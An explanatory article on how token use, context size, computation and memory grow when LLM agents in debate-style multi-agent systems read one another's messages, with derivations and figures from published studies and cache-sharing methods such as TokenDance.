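# Token cost, context growth and long-context degradation when every LLM agent reads every other

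## How agents exchange messages and what a context window holds

In a multi-agent system, several AI programs, each built on a large language model (LLM), work on a common task by writing text to one another. The simplest design lets every member read everything the others write. This is cheap with three members, but the cost rises quickly as the group grows because every other member has to read each message. The amount of reading, its cost, and how well models can use that much text all limit how large the group can usefully be.

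Agents in a group can work on different parts of a task at once and may correct each other's mistakes. An agent assigned only to check may catch errors that the agent doing the work would miss. Checking also matters for oversight, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) traces debate between models back to proposals for helping a judge expose hidden contradictions. Groups do not always bring these benefits. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with single agents on six benchmarks under matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator averaged 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the same kind of group averaged 0.282, compared with 0.568 for a single agent.

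### Tokens, contexts and agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. A model writes one token at a time. Its context is all the tokens it can use when writing the next one: the instructions, the question, any earlier conversation, and whatever part of the answer it has already written.

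The context window is the largest context that a model, or the server running it, accepts. It covers both input and output. The specification of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Current models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have windows of a million tokens. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, nearly everything counts toward that total: standing instructions, every message, tool descriptions, tool results, and the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before its visible answer. If the input alone is too long, the service rejects the request. If the model reaches the limit while writing, the answer breaks off. According to the same page, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which can happen long before the window is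 full.

A model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless", and a chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because a program puts the earlier messages back into the context each time. The provider can store the conversation and do this automatically, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens again. Similarly, an agent can use what another agent wrote only if a program copies that text into its context, and the program must supply the text again for each later call that uses it.

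An agent is a language model run in a loop with its own prompt and its own record of what it has read and written. Many definitions include more. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, gives a common one that includes planning, memory and tool use. The record is what matters for counting tokens. Two agents can be the same model, called twice with different records.

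### The debate protocol

Much of the research on agents that read one another uses or adapts a protocol from 2023, which Du, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, called multiagent debate. It works as follows:

1. Every agent receives the same question and answers it alone.
2. A program sends each agent the answers of all the others, with a request to use them as additional advice.
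3. Every agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat.
4. The most frequent final answer becomes the answer of the group.

A round is one pass in which every agent writes a message after reading the earlier ones. The agents' initial, independent answers count as round 1, although there is nothing yet to read. Papers differ on whether to count these answers as a round. The code of Du and colleagues does, so its two-round debates contain one revision. Wynn and colleagues call the independent answers round zero, so their two-round debates contain two revisions, and each agent answers three times.

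The published code for the protocol is simple. For school mathematics problems, it runs three agents for two rounds. Each agent is just a list of messages, and the program sends the lists in turn to the same version of GPT-3.5. For arithmetic, it draws six random whole numbers below 30 and prompts the agents to evaluate an expression such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which equals 246. The table below shows three agents working through this question, with errors invented for illustration.

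| Agent | Answer in round 1 | Reads before round 2 | Answer in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 236 (takes 15 × 21 to be 305) | Answers of B and C | 246 |
| B | 246 | Answers of A and C | 246 |
| C | 486 (adds 12 and 15 before multiplying) | Answers of A and B | 486 |

A vote after round 1 would have been a three-way tie. The code breaks ties by taking the first answer in the list, here A's 236. After round 2, the correct answer wins by two to one. But if C's working had persuaded B, the vote would have returned 486. Wynn and colleagues observed models frequently switching from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' responses.

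If agents vote right after step 1, the method is voting without exchange, also called self-consistency. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the counterpart to debate, and it is the natural baseline. Both methods draw several answers and take the most common one, but only debate spends tokens on agents reading each other, so any benefit of that reading must appear as a gain over the plain vote.

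### Who reads whom

Debate in this form is an all-to-all exchange, in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. Researchers call the choice between this and several alternatives the communication topology. The names of the topologies vary a good deal between papers, so it is safer to check which agents read each other's messages.

| Arrangement | Who reads whom | Other names |
|---|---|---|
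| No exchange | No agent reads another; a vote or a final program combines the outputs | Independent |
| Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator reads every worker's report; each worker reads only the orchestrator | Centralized, star |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it, or all those before it | Sequential, pipeline |
| Sparse graph | Each agent reads a few of the others | Sparse topology |
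| All-to-all | Each agent reads all the others | Decentralized, fully connected |

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and reads their reports. Designs can also be mixed, for example when an orchestrator's workers exchange some messages directly. The term "chain" has two different meanings. *ST-EVO* (2026) uses it for a workflow in which agents work in sequence, as in MetaGPT and ChatDev. In *COOP²* (2026), agents speak in order and each broadcasts to all those that follow, so the first agent has nothing to read and the last has as much to read as a member of an all-to-all group. A sparse graph directly limits how much each agent reads. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) lets each agent receive messages from at most *k* neighbours, with *k* much smaller than the number of agents.

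Papers also count messages differently. For all-to-all exchange, Kim and colleagues count one message per agent per round, while *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology* counts a message once for every agent that receives it. Ten agents therefore produce 10 messages per round by the first method and 90 by the second. The first method counts messages written, and the second counts messages read, which drive the growth in token cost.

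With an orchestrator, workers no longer read each other, but this does not seem to be enough to keep coordination overhead low, at least in small groups. Kim and colleagues measured this overhead, the extra work of a group relative to a single agent, at 58% with no exchange, 263% with all-to-all exchange and 285% with an orchestrator. Combining an orchestrator with direct exchange brought it to 515%. These figures depend on how many rounds each design runs, so they do not establish which design has less overhead in general.

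The links on a diagram also may not show everything that agents read. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes that a star has few links but may still expose shared information to every agent. In a shared message pool, for example, which *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists as one of four typical structures, agents post to a common store instead of writing to each other. If every agent reads the whole store, each reads the same messages as it would in an all-to-all group.

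Motger and colleagues found that debate research mostly uses fully connected groups of agents that exchange their answers verbatim, keep only a short memory and decide by vote. They attribute this to convention rather than systematic comparison. The popularity of all-to-all exchange is therefore weak evidence that it works best.

### How far back agents read

How much an agent reads depends on both whose messages it sees and how many past rounds it sees. Agents see only the previous round's messages under last-round visibility, and those from all previous rounds under full-transcript visibility.

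In the formal description by Wynn and colleagues, agents see only the last round: each receives the question, its own previous answer and the previous answers of the others. By contrast, the prompt in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) has a section listing, for every earlier round, which agents agreed or disagreed with whom, and why. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a debate in which each agent keeps its accumulated dialogue history and also receives the others' latest answers.

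The original protocol, from Du and colleagues, in effect gives agents full-transcript visibility, though Tian and colleagues describe it as last-round, with agents evaluating the previous round's answers and writing new ones. In Du and colleagues' code, each new message contains only the newest answers. But the code adds that message to the agent's record and submits the whole record to the model, so the model still receives the older answers.

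Last-round and full-transcript visibility are the same with two rounds, because only one round comes before the second. They differ from round 3, when an agent in a group of three has three earlier answers in its context under last-round visibility (its own and two others) and six under full-transcript visibility. Two experiments described as following Du and colleagues can therefore give their agents quite different amounts to read.

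### Context size, total tokens and the bill

Discussions of the cost of agent groups often confuse the size of one agent's context, the group's total tokens, and the bill. The arithmetic example can show the difference. Suppose the question takes 100 tokens and each answer takes 300, ignoring the wording of the prompts. In round 1, each agent reads 100 tokens and writes 300. In round 2, each reads the question, its own first answer and two others, for a total of 1,000 tokens, and writes another 300.

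By the end, each agent's context has reached 1,300 tokens, about an eighth of one percent of GPT-6 Astra's window. Over both rounds, the agents together read 3,300 tokens and write 1,800, for a total of 5,100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the debate costs about 12 cents. Reading accounts for 65% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost.

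Total token use and context size can change independently. If 100 agents each answered the same question once without exchanging messages, they would use 40,000 tokens in total, nearly eight times as many as the debate, yet no agent's context would exceed 400 tokens. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output although it does not appear in the answer. If a program passes on only the visible answers, this reasoning adds nothing to what the other agents read. Reasoning can still enlarge the context of the agent that produced it, since most current Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the conversation by default and Anthropic then bills it as input.

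Caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier processing of repeated text, lowers the price of that input on GPT-6 Astra to $1 per million tokens. Cached tokens still count toward the context window, so caching can lower a group's bill but doesn't free any space in an agent's window.

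## How the amount agents must read grows with agents and rounds

How much a group reads depends on the number of agents *n*, the number of rounds *R*, the question length *q* and the message length *m*, with both lengths in tokens. The derivation below assumes that every agent writes one message of length *m* per round and that a program passes on only this visible message. It ignores standing instructions and tool results. In round 1, agents read only the question.

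### The reading load of one agent

Under last-round visibility, an agent in any later round reads the question and one message from each of the others:

*q* + (*n* − 1)*m*

Some protocols also give the agent its own previous answer, which adds another *m*. The load is the same in round 20 as in round 2, because each new set of messages replaces the old one.

Under full-transcript visibility, an agent in round *r* has before it all *n* messages from each of the *r* − 1 earlier rounds, including its own:

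*q* + *n*(*r* − 1)*m*

This load grows with every round. Under both rules, though, one agent's load grows only in proportion to the number of agents, so doubling the group roughly doubles what each agent has to read.

### The total for the group

All *n* agents carry this load, so the group's reading contains *n* twice, once for the readers and once for the messages. Under last-round visibility, the sum over *R* rounds is:

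*nRq* + *n*(*n* − 1)(*R* − 1)*m*

Under full-transcript visibility, each agent has no earlier messages to read in round 1, *n* in round 2, 2*n* in round 3, and so on. Since 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*R* − 1) equals *R*(*R* − 1)/2, the sum is:

*nRq* + *n*²*mR*(*R* − 1)/2

The agents also write *nRm* tokens in both cases. The earlier arithmetic debate had three agents, two rounds, a 100-token question and 300-token answers. The second formula gives 600 + 2,700 = 3,300 tokens read for that debate, which matches the direct count.

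In large groups, the message terms make up most of the total, which then grows on the order of *n*²*R* under last-round visibility and *n*²*R*² under full-transcript visibility. Agents that see the full transcript read about *R*/2 times as much as agents that see only the last round, which is about the same amount with two rounds and ten times as much with twenty.

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, give a similar total for a debate. In this section's notation, it is *n*(*q* + (*n* − 1)(*R* − 1)*m* + *Rm*), including the tokens written. They count the question once per agent, although each agent reads it again in every round. The repeated readings are a small share of the total when *n* is large.

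Their formula was a step toward calculating how many tokens it takes to measure each agent's contribution. The usual method, leave-one-out, removes one agent and runs the whole debate again. Each rerun uses on the order of *n*²*R* tokens, so testing every agent uses on the order of *n*³*R*. Cui and colleagues replace the rerun with one extra round, in which they prompt the remaining agents to answer again while disregarding the agent under test. They estimate that this round uses on the order of *n* tokens, but they count only the new prompts and answers. The agents must also reread the messages they are reconsidering, so the reading in this round still grows with *n*². The method saves tokens by running one round instead of *R*.

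### Why the growth is quadratic and not exponential

A new agent has to read a message from every existing agent, and each of them has to read one from the new agent. The tenth agent therefore adds 18 readings to each round, and the hundredth adds 198. Doubling the size of a large group roughly quadruples the number of readings per round.

The total reading grows quadratically with the number of agents, though people often call the growth exponential. Going from 10 to 20 agents increases the quadratic term about fourfold. If growth were exponential, each added agent would multiply the total by a fixed factor, and with a factor of two, the same increase in agents would multiply the reading by 1,024. A token budget 100 times larger allows about ten times as many agents under quadratic growth, but would allow only six more if each agent doubled the total.

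Growth could still be exponential if messages became longer. If every agent copied everything it had just read into its own answer, messages would become about *n* times as long each round. In a group of ten, a message in round 4 would be more than a thousand times as long as one in round 1. The quadratic result therefore depends on messages staying roughly the same length.

### A worked example

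Let the question and each message take 500 tokens, or about 375 English words. The table gives the reading in round 4 alone.

| Agents | Last round: one agent | Last round: group | Full transcript: one agent | Full transcript: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 15,500 | 155,000 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5 million | 150,500 | 15 million |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 billion |

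From each row to the next, one agent's load grows about tenfold and the group's about a hundredfold. GPT-6 Astra's limit of 922,000 input tokens applies to one agent's load. If agents read the full transcript, a group of 1,000 would exceed the limit in round 3, when each agent must read about a million tokens. In round 4, the largest group that fits has 614 agents. If agents see only the last round, up to 1,844 fit, however many rounds they run.

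Over all four rounds, ten agents that can each see the full transcript read 320,000 tokens in total. The question and the messages that agents read contain only 15,500 tokens of distinct text, so the agents read each token about 21 times on average. With 1,000 agents, the average is about 2,000.

In *AgentTaxo*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) identify such duplicated tokens as a major source of cost and delay in existing multi-agent systems, and call them a "communication tax". They sort agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers, and find that systems frequently reuse reasoning results for validation. Duplication therefore also occurs outside debates. A verifier must read reasoning to check it, so some of the duplicated tokens are used for checking.

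### When one agent's own context grows with the square

The formulas assume that each agent writes one message per round, so one agent's load is proportional to *n*. *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes MacNet, a system where this assumption does not hold. Its agents work in sequence on an artifact, such as a program, a story or the answer to a question. In its densest arrangement, the mesh, each of *n* positions passes its work to every later position, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links.

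At each position, an agent called an actor produces the artifact. On each link, another agent, a critic, gives instructions for improving it, and critic and actors exchange several turns. The dialogues therefore belong to the links, and their number grows with the square of the number of positions. If nothing limits what agents inherit, the last actor receives them all. Let *p* be the length of an agent's role description, *i* that of an instruction, *s* that of an artifact and *k* the maximum number of exchanges between neighbours. The context of the last actor is then:

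*q* + *p* + *s* + (2*k* − 1)(*i* + *s*)[*n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 2(*n* − 2)]

The term *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of links. The 2(*n* − 2) seems to account for merging the incoming artifacts, since combining *n* − 1 of them two at a time takes *n* − 2 steps. For large *n*, the expression approaches (2*k* − 1)(*i* + *s*)*n*²/2.

MacNet avoids this with what its developers call memory control. When a dialogue ends, only the finished artifact moves on, and later agents cannot see the discussion that produced it. The last actor then has to deal only with the *n* − 1 links that lead directly to it:

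*q* + *p* + *s* + *k*(*i* + *s*)[(*n* − 1) + 2(*n* − 2)]

This approaches 3*k*(*i* + *s*)*n*, so it grows in proportion to *n*. Suppose an instruction and an artifact together take 500 tokens and *k* is 3, the limit in the experiments. Leaving out the small terms at the start, the last of 10 actors would have to read about 153,000 tokens without memory control and 37,500 with it. With 64 actors, the largest network tested, the last would have to read 5.35 million tokens without memory control, several times more than a million-token context window holds, and 280,500 with it.

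The linear result assumes that artifacts keep the same length, but in the experiments they became about 7.5 times longer as a network grew from 1 position to 16. If artifacts in a mesh lengthen in the same way, the last actor's context still grows faster than *n*. The result also describes only one agent. The mesh still has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, each with its own dialogue, so the total for the group remains at least quadratic.

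The MacNet paper reports collaboration among more than a thousand agents, but most of these are critics. For example, a mesh with 64 positions has 64 actors and 2,016 critics.

Memory control also has drawbacks in deep networks, where agents can lose track of distant work and an artifact sometimes reverts to an earlier version. But denser exchange did not guarantee better results. A random network, made by removing links from the mesh, had a slightly higher average quality score (0.652 against 0.632) and took about 52% less time. *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, which used GPT-3.5 in these experiments, reports that quality levelled off as networks grew and that about 16 positions is a reasonable choice.

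### Measured growth in debates

*GroupDebate* (2024) measured token use in debates between GPT-3.5 agents. With four rounds, going from one agent to eight multiplied total tokens by 36 on GSM8K (school mathematics), 44 on arithmetic and 49 on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). Linear growth would give a factor of 8 and purely quadratic growth 64. The results lie between the two because the question and each agent's own writing add terms that grow only linearly with *n*. When written tokens are included, the last-round formula gives a factor of 29 if the question and a message are equally long, and 50 if the question's length is negligible.

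This is only a rough comparison, because the debates in *GroupDebate* already used summaries. After each round, a model summarized the other agents' answers separately for each agent, who also kept the earlier summaries and its own earlier answers. Producing the summaries takes on the order of *n*²*R* tokens, since the model has to read all the other agents' answers for each agent. Rereading the earlier summaries and answers takes on the order of *nR*² tokens. Summaries keep each debater's context from growing with the number of agents, but the summarizing step still has to read an amount of text that grows quadratically with that number.

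Comparisons that start from more than one agent and more than one round show similar growth. With four rounds, going from four agents to six multiplied the tokens by 1.7 to 1.9 on the same three tasks, where linear growth would give 1.5 and quadratic growth 2.25. With six agents, going from three rounds to four multiplied them by 1.6 to 1.8, where linear growth would give 1.33 and quadratic growth 1.78. The increase from one round to four, with four agents, was much larger, at 17 to 29 times, but a single round uses very few tokens because it involves neither exchange nor summaries.

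In these tests, three agents debating for five rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic from 50% to 98%, using 101 times as many tokens as a single agent. On GSM8K, four agents debating for five rounds raised it from 76% to 88%, using 90 times as many. Both comparisons are with one answer from one agent, so they don't show how accurate a vote among agents that hadn't read each other's answers would have been with the same number of tokens.

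The method that *GroupDebate* proposes divides the agents into groups. It works in stages:

1. Agents debate within their own group for a few rounds, usually two.
2. A model summarizes the results of each group and puts the summary in a shared pool.
3. Every agent reads the summaries from the pool, and the next stage begins.

With *g* groups, an agent reads about *n*/*g* messages in a round within its group, and *g* summaries at the start of a new stage. In a system of a hundred agents in ten groups, each agent would read about ten texts each time instead of about a hundred. Adding groups reduces the reading within each group but increases the number of summaries each agent reads. If the number of groups grows with the square root of *n*, these two amounts stay in balance and the total read by all agents grows with *n*^1.5. Ten times as many agents then use about 32 times as many tokens,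 instead of 100 times as many.

In the experiments, which used four to six agents and three or four rounds, grouping saved 19% to 58% of the tokens. The headline figure is up to 51.7%, but the detailed results show 58.1% for four agents and four rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the same dataset, ordinary debate could not run with six agents because the input exceeded GPT-3.5's limit even with summaries.

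Accuracy rose as well, from 64% to 80% on MMLU and from 90% to 92% on GSM8K with six agents and four rounds. With eight agents on MMLU, four pairs used 10% fewer tokens than two groups of four and were also more accurate. *GroupDebate* does not establish why smaller groups did better. Its results come from one old model, and the group sizes are too small to test the *n*^1.5 prediction, so the results support the saving much better than the growth rate.

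### Turns, tokens and team size

Kim and colleagues made the broadest measurements, covering 260 configurations of models, benchmarks and designs. They counted turns, which are exchanges of reasoning and response, rather than only messages between agents. The overhead percentages reported earlier are increases in turns over a single agent.

| Design | Turns | Overhead | Success rate | Success per 1,000 tokens |
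|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 0.466 | 67.7 |
| No exchange | 11.4 | 58% | 0.370 | 42.4 |
| All-to-all | 26.1 | 263% | 0.477 | 23.9 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 0.463 | 21.5 |
| Orchestrator with direct exchange | 44.3 | 515% | 0.452 | 13.6 |

Averaged over all benchmarks, all-to-all exchange barely improved on a single agent, while success per 1,000 tokens fell by a factor of 2.8. With an orchestrator, it fell by a factor of 3.1. A drop is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues also report that all designs had matched budgets of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. If the designs used equal numbers of tokens, success per token would differ only as much as the success rates do, which is about 2% between a single agent and all-to-all exchange. The efficiency figures may include tokens outside the matched budget, such as those spent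 on reading.

They also fitted a curve to the number of turns:

turns = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The fit explains 97% of the variation in the averages, with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 1.685 to 1.763. Kim and colleagues explain an exponent between 1 and 2 as quadratic message growth held back by practical limits. That would make it a measurement of the growth derived above, but this interpretation is doubtful for several reasons.

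The fit pools different designs, and the standard setups in the main experiments have only one agent, three agents, or three agents and an orchestrator. Changing the team size along the curve therefore also changes the design. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, but groups of three averaged 11.4 turns without exchange and 26.1 with all-to-all exchange. A curve that depends only on *n* cannot represent this more than twofold difference between designs with the same team size.

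The settings also largely determine the number of turns. The all-to-all groups had three agents, three rounds and three steps per agent in each round, for a total of 27 steps, which is close to the 26.1 turns measured. With the number of rounds and steps fixed, doubling the agents would double the turns. The amount of reading grows with the square of the number of agents, because each turn also has more text to process. Counting turns doesn't measure this extra text, so the exponent of 1.724 neither confirms nor contradicts the quadratic formula for tokens.

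Kim and colleagues extrapolate the curve to about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave too little reasoning for each agent. Their test of larger teams, which ran two Google models with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents, gives a less definite limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then declined. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the all-to-all design peaked earlier, and the gains from an orchestrator diminished beyond five agents. The best size evidently depends on the model and the design, but two models are too few to show how, and Kim and colleagues describe this part of the work as preliminary.

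### Tokens per agent and tokens in total

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) covers a wider range of team sizes. Groups of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library management system. All the agents used Kimi K2 Turbo, and the roles, prompts and task descriptions were fixed. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. For a cinema booking system, one of the eight applications, the minimum was at six agents.

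It would be easy to read this as showing that eight agents are the cheapest choice. They are not, because total token use kept rising with the number of agents. Tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share the same work. Suppose that a project needs a fixed amount of work *a*, that each agent adds its own cost *b*, and that mutual reading adds *cn*². The total is *a* + *bn* + *cn*², and the cost per agent is:

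*a*/*n* + *b* + *cn*

The first term falls as the group grows and the last one rises. The sum is lowest when *n* is the square root of *a*/*c*, where the terms for fixed work and mutual reading are equal. A minimum at eight agents would mean that *a* is 64 times *c*.

This model is only an illustration, and Wu and colleagues did not fit it. But the upturn in tokens per agent does show that the total grows faster than the number of agents, at least beyond eight. If each new agent added the same number of tokens, the average per agent would keep falling or level off. Wu and colleagues could not separate communication from the rest of the work, so it is unclear whether the additional tokens come from reading messages, duplicated work or longer outputs. The curves also leave out the quality of the applications, so they cannot be used to identify the most useful team size.

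Wu and colleagues also warn against treating the number of possible links as a measure of token use. In their system, specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, so the number of links grows with *n* instead of *n*². Compared with MetaGPT, an existing system of agents with assigned roles, it made fewer model calls on average (10 against 15) but used about four times as many tokens (7,637 against 1,896). It also completed more of the required functionality (84% against 51%). The coordinator reduced the number of exchanges, but each one involved more text, which means a higher *m*. At a fixed team size, longer messages can easily outweigh the saving from fewer links.

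## What the reading costs in computation, memory and money

The growth formulas count tokens, but the computation per token varies. A token takes more computation in a long context than in a short one, and much less if the server has already processed the same text for another agent. Providers' prices only partly reflect these differences.

### Prefill, writing and the KV cache

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, then uses the results as weights in an average of those tokens' values. This step, called attention, lets earlier text affect later text. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this separately with shorter lists.

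A server handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input, many tokens at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Later text does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) explains that prefill is heavy on computation, while memory limits the speed of writing. For each token it writes, the processor must read the model's weights and the whole cache, but it does little arithmetic with them.

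### How large the cache is

The cache holds one key and one value per token for every layer and every key-value head. Its size per token is therefore:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The open model Qwen2.5-14B is a good example because its configuration is public. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 48 layers, 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads. The head size is 128 numbers, which *Reviser* (2026) also gives for the family's 7B and 32B models. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes (192 KiB) of memory for each token of about four characters.

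In the earlier example of 100 agents with 500-token messages, each agent has a context of 50,000 tokens under last-round visibility. The cache for one such context takes 9.8 GB, and 100 separate copies take 983 GB. In *TokenDance*, Bian, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, of which about 45 GB was available for caches. That is enough for four of these caches, so the group would need 25 such GPUs to keep all 100 in memory at once.

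Nearly all of this is duplication. The question and all 100 messages contain only 50,500 tokens of distinct text, and one cache for that text takes 9.9 GB. The total size of separate caches grows with the square of the number of agents, *n*, because both the number of caches and the length of each grow with *n*, whereas a single shared cache grows in proportion to *n*.

### How much computation the reading takes

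Computation has one part that is linear in the number of tokens and one that is quadratic in the length of the context.

The linear part of the computation comes from passing every token through the model's weights. Qwen, the model's developer, reports that the 14B model has 13.1 billion parameters, excluding the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 26.2 billion operations, regardless of its position in the text.

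The attention part depends on how much text comes before. Comparing a query with one earlier key takes 128 multiplications and 128 additions in each of the 40 query heads, or 10,240 operations. Adding the matching value to the average takes another 10,240. Over 48 layers, each earlier token therefore adds 983,040 operations. Using eight key-value heads instead of 40 makes the cache five times smaller but does not reduce this number, because all 40 query heads still compare their queries with the earlier keys.

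During prefill, a token in a context of *T* tokens has on average *T*/2 tokens before it. The prefill of the whole context then takes about:

26.2 billion × *T* + 491,520 × *T*²

Attention takes as much computation as everything else when a model reads a context of about 53,300 tokens, so the 100-agent group's 50,000-token contexts are close to that length. For a single new token, the two are equal when about 26,700 tokens precede it.

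Without sharing, each of the *n* agents needs its own prefill of about *nm* tokens. Across the group, the part of the computation that is linear in context length grows with *n*², while the attention part is *n* times the square of *nm*, so it grows with *n*³. *KVCOMM* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives quadratic growth in the number of agents for the total prefill. That is right for the number of tokens and the linear part, but attention grows faster because, as the paper also notes, it takes computation proportional to the square of the prompt length, and in an all-to-all group the prompt lengthens with every agent.

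The table shows the prefill for one round under last-round visibility, in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of operations.

| Agents | Tokens per context | Linear part | Attention part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 131 | 123 | 254 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 13,100 | 122,900 | 136,000 |

Going from 10 to 100 agents multiplies the total by about 180, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 535. Cubic growth would multiply it by 1,000 each time, and the increase approaches that factor only when attention makes up nearly all of the computation. The last row is hypothetical for this model because its context window holds only 131,072 tokens.

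### What a shared cache saves

If all 100 agents could share one cache for the messages, the server would do the prefill once instead of 100 times. This would take 2.5 quadrillion operations instead of 254 quadrillion, and the server would store about 10 GB instead of nearly a terabyte.

Agents that share a cache still have to write their own tokens, and the model must compare each new token's query with every key in the context. If each agent writes 500 tokens, the group's writing takes about 3.8 quadrillion operations, 2.5 quadrillion of them for attention. Sharing cuts the total for prefill and writing from 258 to 6.3 quadrillion operations, or about 41-fold. Writing makes up 60% of the new total, up from a small part without sharing. The attention work in writing grows with *n*², because *n* agents each attend to a context proportional to *n*, so sharing reduces the total's growth from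 cubic to quadratic.

Even when all requests share one stored copy of the prefix, standard serving software reads the whole prefix from memory separately for each request at every step. For the 100 agents, that is 983 GB of cache read for every 100 tokens written. *GraniKV* (Jeon and Yoo, 2026) uses attention methods that process the shared part for all requests together. They keep it in one continuous region of memory, handle each request's own text separately, and then combine the two results. The memory traffic for the shared text no longer grows with the number of requests, although each request still has its own queries to compute.

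With 16,000 shared tokens, this multiplied the number of tokens generated per second by 1.98 on Qwen2.5-14B and by 2.16 on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it multiplied it by only 1.57, because the model ran on four GPUs and communication between them took up more of the time. Short shared texts produced no gain. The tests used real chatbot users' conversations placed after a common prompt, so they measure serving with a long shared prefix, not debates between agents.

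### Why ordinary prefix caching misses shared messages

Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang already compare each new prompt with stored ones from the first token, reuse the cache up to the first difference, and compute the rest. This works well for a single conversation, where each request repeats the last one and adds to it.

An agent's prompt often begins with private text, such as its role and its own earlier messages. Suppose this private text takes 800 tokens for agent A and 1,100 for agent B. The same message from agent C then starts at token 801 in A's prompt and token 1,101 in B's. Prefix caching stops where the private texts first differ, even if the 50,000 tokens after them are identical.

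The server cannot copy C's part of the cache unchanged from one prompt to the other, because stored keys depend on their position. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that increases along the text. A server can correct for this exactly by rotating the stored keys to match their new position. The harder problem is that, in every layer after the first, a token's key and value also depend on the text before it, so the same sentence has slightly different keys and values after A's history than after B's.

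Position-independent caching allows some error. One method, CacheBlend, rotates the stored keys to their new positions and compares them with freshly computed keys to find the tokens where the two differ most. It recomputes only those tokens and reuses the cache for the rest.

### How TokenDance shares caches across a round

CacheBlend works on one request at a time. If 100 agents read the same messages, it repeats the analysis 100 times and ends with 100 full caches. TokenDance, the system that Bian and colleagues built on vLLM, handles all the agents in a round together:

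1. The program that runs the agents puts a separator between the private history and each shared message. The server can then identify a message by its content, wherever it appears in the prompt.
2. The server groups requests from the same round whose prompts have the same length and the same cached parts. Other requests go into separate groups or through the ordinary process.
3. For each group, the server rotates the stored keys and looks for the tokens that need recomputing in one joint pass. It then updates those tokens separately in each agent's cache.
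4. The server chooses the cache that deviates least from the shared text as the master and stores it in full. For every other agent, it stores only the blocks of 32 tokens that differ from the master.
5. When an agent needs its cache again, the server loads the master layer by layer and replaces the differing blocks on the way to the GPU. It never has to store a second full copy.

Step 2 requires all prompts in a group to have the same length, but histories differ in length, which is part of the reason prefix caching fails. An application may have to pad or trim the histories to get the full benefit.

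Bian and colleagues ran 10 multi-agent sessions with 250 requests in total on Qwen2.5-14B. The caches took 41.5 GiB, or 99.3% of the available pool, compared with 24.8 GiB (59.2%) for 250 independent requests. Duplication accounts for only part of this difference, because agents also keep their memory for the next round, while independent requests free theirs as soon as they finish. Latency differed much less than memory use. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 136 seconds in the multi-agent sessions and at least 125 seconds for the independent requests.

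In a round with eight agents, 91% to 97% of cache blocks matched in pairwise comparisons. The server had already copied the same stored messages into all the caches, so this figure measures how well they compress, not how similar they would be if the server had computed each one exactly.

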